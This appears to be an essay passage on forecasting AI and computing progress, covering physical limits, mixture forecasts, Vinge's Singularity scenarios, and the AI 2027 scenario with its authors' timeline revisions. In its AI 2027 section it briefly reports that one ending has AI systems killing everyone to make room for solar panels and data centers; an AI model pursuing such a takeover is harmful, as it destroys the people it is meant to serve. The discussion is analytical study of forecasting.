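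A limit can also give the latest date by which a trend in its current form must end. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit of information it erases, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, engineers could cut its energy use by a factor of more than 200,000, or about 18 halvings. At one halving every two and a half years, they would reach the limit in the late 2060s, though the trend may well stop sooner.

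Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and physicists have designed circuits that erase almost none. Anyone who took the 2060s as the end of all progress in computing would be repeating Newcomb's mistake about flight, treating the limits of known methods as laws of nature. In the 1998 discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that even beings who passed through a Singularity would not fly faster than light. Vinge replied that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. That is a fair general warning, but it gives little reason to doubt the light-speed limit, which follows from relativity, a theory that has passed a century of tests.

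Physical limits also leave most questions open, because they allow for both superhuman machines in 2040 and a world in which chips stopped improving in 2027.

### Ranges that allow for a break

A forecaster with a good record of past data can give a range of outcomes. The error formula for a random walk gives a wider range the further ahead the forecast goes, but it is valid only if the average rate of change stays the same. To allow for a change in the trend, the forecaster can make one forecast in which the trend holds and another in which it breaks, and weight each by its probability.

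Suppose a solar module costs $100 today, and the forecaster has 20 years of past price changes. If the trend holds, the price falls by about 10 percent a year. If the trend breaks, the fall stops at once and only the random shocks remain. The table shows the price in 20 years, assuming an 80 percent chance that the trend holds.

| | Trend holds | Trend breaks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in ten of a price below | $4 | $42 | $5 |
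| Even chance of a price below | $14 | $100 | $18 |
| One chance in ten of a price above | $46 | $236 | $110 |
| Chance of a price above $50 | 8% | 85% | 24% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 8.4 percent plus 0.2 × 84.9 percent. Allowing for a break hardly changes the median forecast, but it nearly triples the chance that solar modules will still cost more than half their current price. Someone planning a power grid might care more about that chance than about the median.

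A break should also become more likely the further ahead the forecast looks. A 20 percent chance over 20 years is about 1.1 percent a year, which comes to 5 percent over five years and 36 percent over forty. The example also ignores that a break in the fifteenth year would throw the forecast off much less than one today, and that a break could speed up the fall instead of ending it.

Brendan Halstead made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. The group's model forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Halstead's estimates, the model put the chance of one at 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this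 was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. For 2030, this is equivalent to giving the model six-sevenths of the weight and giving the rest to a world in which the automated coder arrives after that January.

Nobody can calculate such weights from the trend alone. A forecaster could count how often similar trends have broken, but would have to decide which trends are similar. The mixture also runs from $5 to $110, more than a twentyfold range, and forecasters can always protect themselves by widening a range. A single outcome can't show that a 24 percent chance was wrong, so readers need a long record of such forecasts to judge whether the forecaster's probabilities are any good.

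### Warning signs

A conditional forecast predicts what will follow if something else happens first. Vinge made one in 1998 in his reply to Max More. He imagined someone in 2050 having to write an essay on why it had been obvious all along that no Singularity would come. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which a software system's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness.

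If software effectiveness is the base-ten logarithm of hardware effectiveness, then hardware with an effectiveness of 1,000 gives software an effectiveness of 3. Making the hardware a thousand times better only doubles the software's effectiveness to 6, and doubling it again would take a further millionfold improvement. In such a world, every attempt to build a very large system would fail, however fast the chips became.

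Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his own wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. Whether software has followed the rule depends on that measure. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the relationship in Murphy's Counterpoint. But it also finds that the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, so software has not followed the rule if effectiveness is measured by what customers pay.

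Vinge wanted an early sign of which future was coming. He proposed watching how people built their largest systems rather than whether software projects failed, because some would fail either way. If programming remained a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, a Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. He thought people would accept some unpredictability even where lives depended on it, as they had long done with dogs.

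In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) noted that people had long worked on methods such as neural networks and genetic programming, and that the hardware might at last be good enough. He described programming as an exercise in evolution, embryology, or "training/teaching".

Seven years after that talk, and fourteen after the original proposal, a neural network running on two graphics cards won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The method then spread to speech, translation and language. Engineers now write the procedure that trains a large language model, but nobody writes the rules it uses to answer, and it can give different answers to the same question. Vinge's sign therefore appeared close to the time he suggested.

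The strength of this sign as evidence for a Singularity depends on how likely the sign was without one. Suppose a forecaster in 1998 gave a Singularity and Murphy's Counterpoint even odds, and thought biological methods had a 90 percent chance of taking over if a Singularity was coming and a 30 percent chance under Murphy's Counterpoint. Seeing those methods take over would raise the probability of a Singularity to 75 percent. If the chance under Murphy's Counterpoint were 60 percent instead, the probability of a Singularity would rise only to 60 percent. Neural networks that recognize faces and translate menus would have been worth building even if machines never came near human ability, so the success of 2012 was modest evidence. AI agents that finish hours of research work on their own are much better evidence, because Murphy's Counterpoint gives little reason to expect them.

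In his reply to Anders Sandberg, Vinge added another sign: the most effective research organizations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. He also listed lasting technological unemployment, but this may come too slowly to serve as a warning if, as he thought, the change is extremely fast once it begins.

### Trees and matrices

Forecasters can combine conditional forecasts into a scenario, a story of how one future might unfold, and can prepare several scenarios at once. Vinge recommended this to programmers in a 2005 talk. "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated," he said, and he was just as wary of any "single grand projection". Yet three of his four scenarios are based on possible shapes of the hardware curve: a collapse, in which some flaw or attack disables chips everywhere; a leveling off, which he called "Legacy Software Forever"; and continued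 growth that leads to a Singularity. In the fourth, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. He still relied on the trend, but now considered more than one way it might continue, and he admitted that his scenarios did not cover every possible surprise.

In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick arranged possible futures as branches of a tree. On some branches, no Singularity comes because there is a disaster or progress stays at an ordinary pace. Seven others lead to one by different routes: artificial intelligence, brain enhancement, neuroscience, uploading, networks that combine people's minds, nanotechnology and genetics. On the last branch, people set out to cause a Singularity, as Yudkowsky then proposed to do.

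Like Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, most of Broderick's seven start from more powerful computers, so they could easily fail together. A tree without probabilities also doesn't show readers which branches are more likely.

In the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter proposed a more systematic method, which was to gather every scenario, including those without a Singularity, and find the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a matrix. Each cell is then a set of answers, and an empty cell is a future that nobody has yet worked out. A small example can be built from two questions that Vinge often raised.

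| | Software keeps up | Software falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware keeps improving** | Singularity | Bigger and bigger failed projects |
| **Hardware levels off** | Not described in the 2005 talk | Legacy Software Forever |

The matrix includes a future that Vinge left out of his 2005 talk, in which programmers keep finding better methods for machines that no longer improve. With ten yes-or-no questions, the matrix would have 1,024 cells, too many to study one by one. Vinge said that a science fiction writer could find a story in almost every cell, but that concentrating on three or four scenarios is sometimes more powerful.

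Porter also treats the answers as independent, but they may not be. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how one of Porter's cells could turn into another. In his scenario, programmers fail to use ever faster hardware, so customers stop demanding it and manufacturers slow down, ending Moore's law even though no physical barrier stands in the way. Vinge called the years that follow the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined aging enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

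He went on to three longer futures for a world without superhuman minds:

- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and one day the missiles fly.
- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully, education spreads, and people enjoy thousands of years of prosperity.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters and recoveries follow each other, and the most valuable people are archaeologists who can revive lost technology.

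Vinge considered the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. In its summary of Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, the Long Now Foundation calls the Wheel of Time the most probable of the three scenarios, a claim that does not appear in his own notes.

Scenarios can be useful even when nobody knows which is right. In his talk, Vinge looked for actions that would help in most of them. He recommended research on extending healthy life, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years have reason to plan that far ahead. He also recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. He wrote that the settlements would probably matter even in a Singularity, though in ways nobody could now conceive.

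### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, is far more detailed than Vinge's. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published it in April 2025, and it begins with clumsy AI agents in the middle of that year. During 2027, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence. In one of the two endings, AI systems kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers.

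The AI Futures Project considered 2027 the most likely year, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. The most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers exaggerated the team's change of mind by comparing its old most likely year with a new median.

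The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's creators, for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
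| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the forecasts changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The table uses a different milestone, so its dates are not comparable with these.

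The revision depends heavily on a single, uncertain measurement. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. If governments intervene to slow progress, the forecast's condition won't be met and it will go untested.

### The danger of a good story

Adding events to a scenario makes it less probable, because all of them have to happen, but often makes it seem more probable to readers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though its scenario could happen only if relations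 were broken off.

The same arithmetic applies to a scenario about AI. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a probability of about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step plausible may still believe the ending. Good writing makes this mistake more likely. *AI 2027* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting its material and says, "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours."

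Critics raised similar objections. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report, says that the scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, a specialist in managing AI risks, who thinks the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society. Murray's point is more useful, because the story may have left out such delays to avoid being dull.

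Forecasters can reply that a story with dates and numbers exposes assumptions that a single probability would hide. Someone who rejects the conclusion of *AI 2027* can say which step fails. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction its own page, with evidence on both sides and a note of what would change the verdict. The *AI 2027* team, checking its own predictions, found a clear miss in the one that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to computing power in mid-2026. The team also considers public interest in AI its largest error among the measures it tracks, though it suspects it chose a poor survey.

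Kokotajlo writes a detailed scenario, then checks whether events are following it and adjusts his forecast if they are going faster or slower. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the pace of measurable progress at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's and projected that, at that speed, the scenario's 2027 events would stretch from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The method tolerates errors in timing, but it assumes that events are on the right path. A scenario can match the early test scores and still have the wrong ending, since its most dramatic claims concern machines that do not exist yet.

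Kokotajlo's earlier record counts in his favor. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who overlooked the date on his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". But people remember that scenario because it did well, and nobody has counted the forgotten ones that did not. So a scenario seems to be a good way to find out what a forecaster believes, but a poor guide to how likely it is.

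### Trends, judgment and frequent updates

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined three trends to forecast the automated coder: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, an uplift of 2, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

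The answer depends strongly on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average. With that value, the same method gives September 2027. With 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift, it gives May 2029.

Each forecaster in the group weighted the three methods, which gave surprisingly similar dates. Kokotajlo took some comfort from this. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had even looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift estimates. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached it.

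Forecasters use judgment again after the calculation. Lifland usually moves the model's date for automated coding later, to allow for mistakes he has not found. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose 2030 and now thinks his date was better. He moves the dates for subsequent milestones earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Such adjustments are hard to check, but the group publishes them separately from the model's output, so readers can see how much of each forecast comes from the trend.

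Others try to make forecasts easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that asked people to predict the coming year, which the organizers repeated for 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, though it puts the chance at only about 6 percent. It says Anthropic ideally would also have named intermediate steps that people could check. Predictions in headlines often lack even a deadline. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", a prediction that would not be contradicted if it arrived later.

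Forecasters who update frequently can give too much weight to the latest news. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that expected dates for transformative AI moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then moved even further away than before in the second half of the year. In 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates moved closer again.

Reversing a forecast can be reasonable, since new evidence can point either way. But forecasters who can tell in advance which way their next revision will go should make it immediately, and those whose forecasts keep reversing are probably giving each new result too much weight. Kokotajlo's median moved about two years later between April and November 2025, then about a year and a half earlier between January and April 2026. He attributed most of the second change to faster progress in AI programming over three to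 five months, which is a short period to rely on for a forecast three years ahead.
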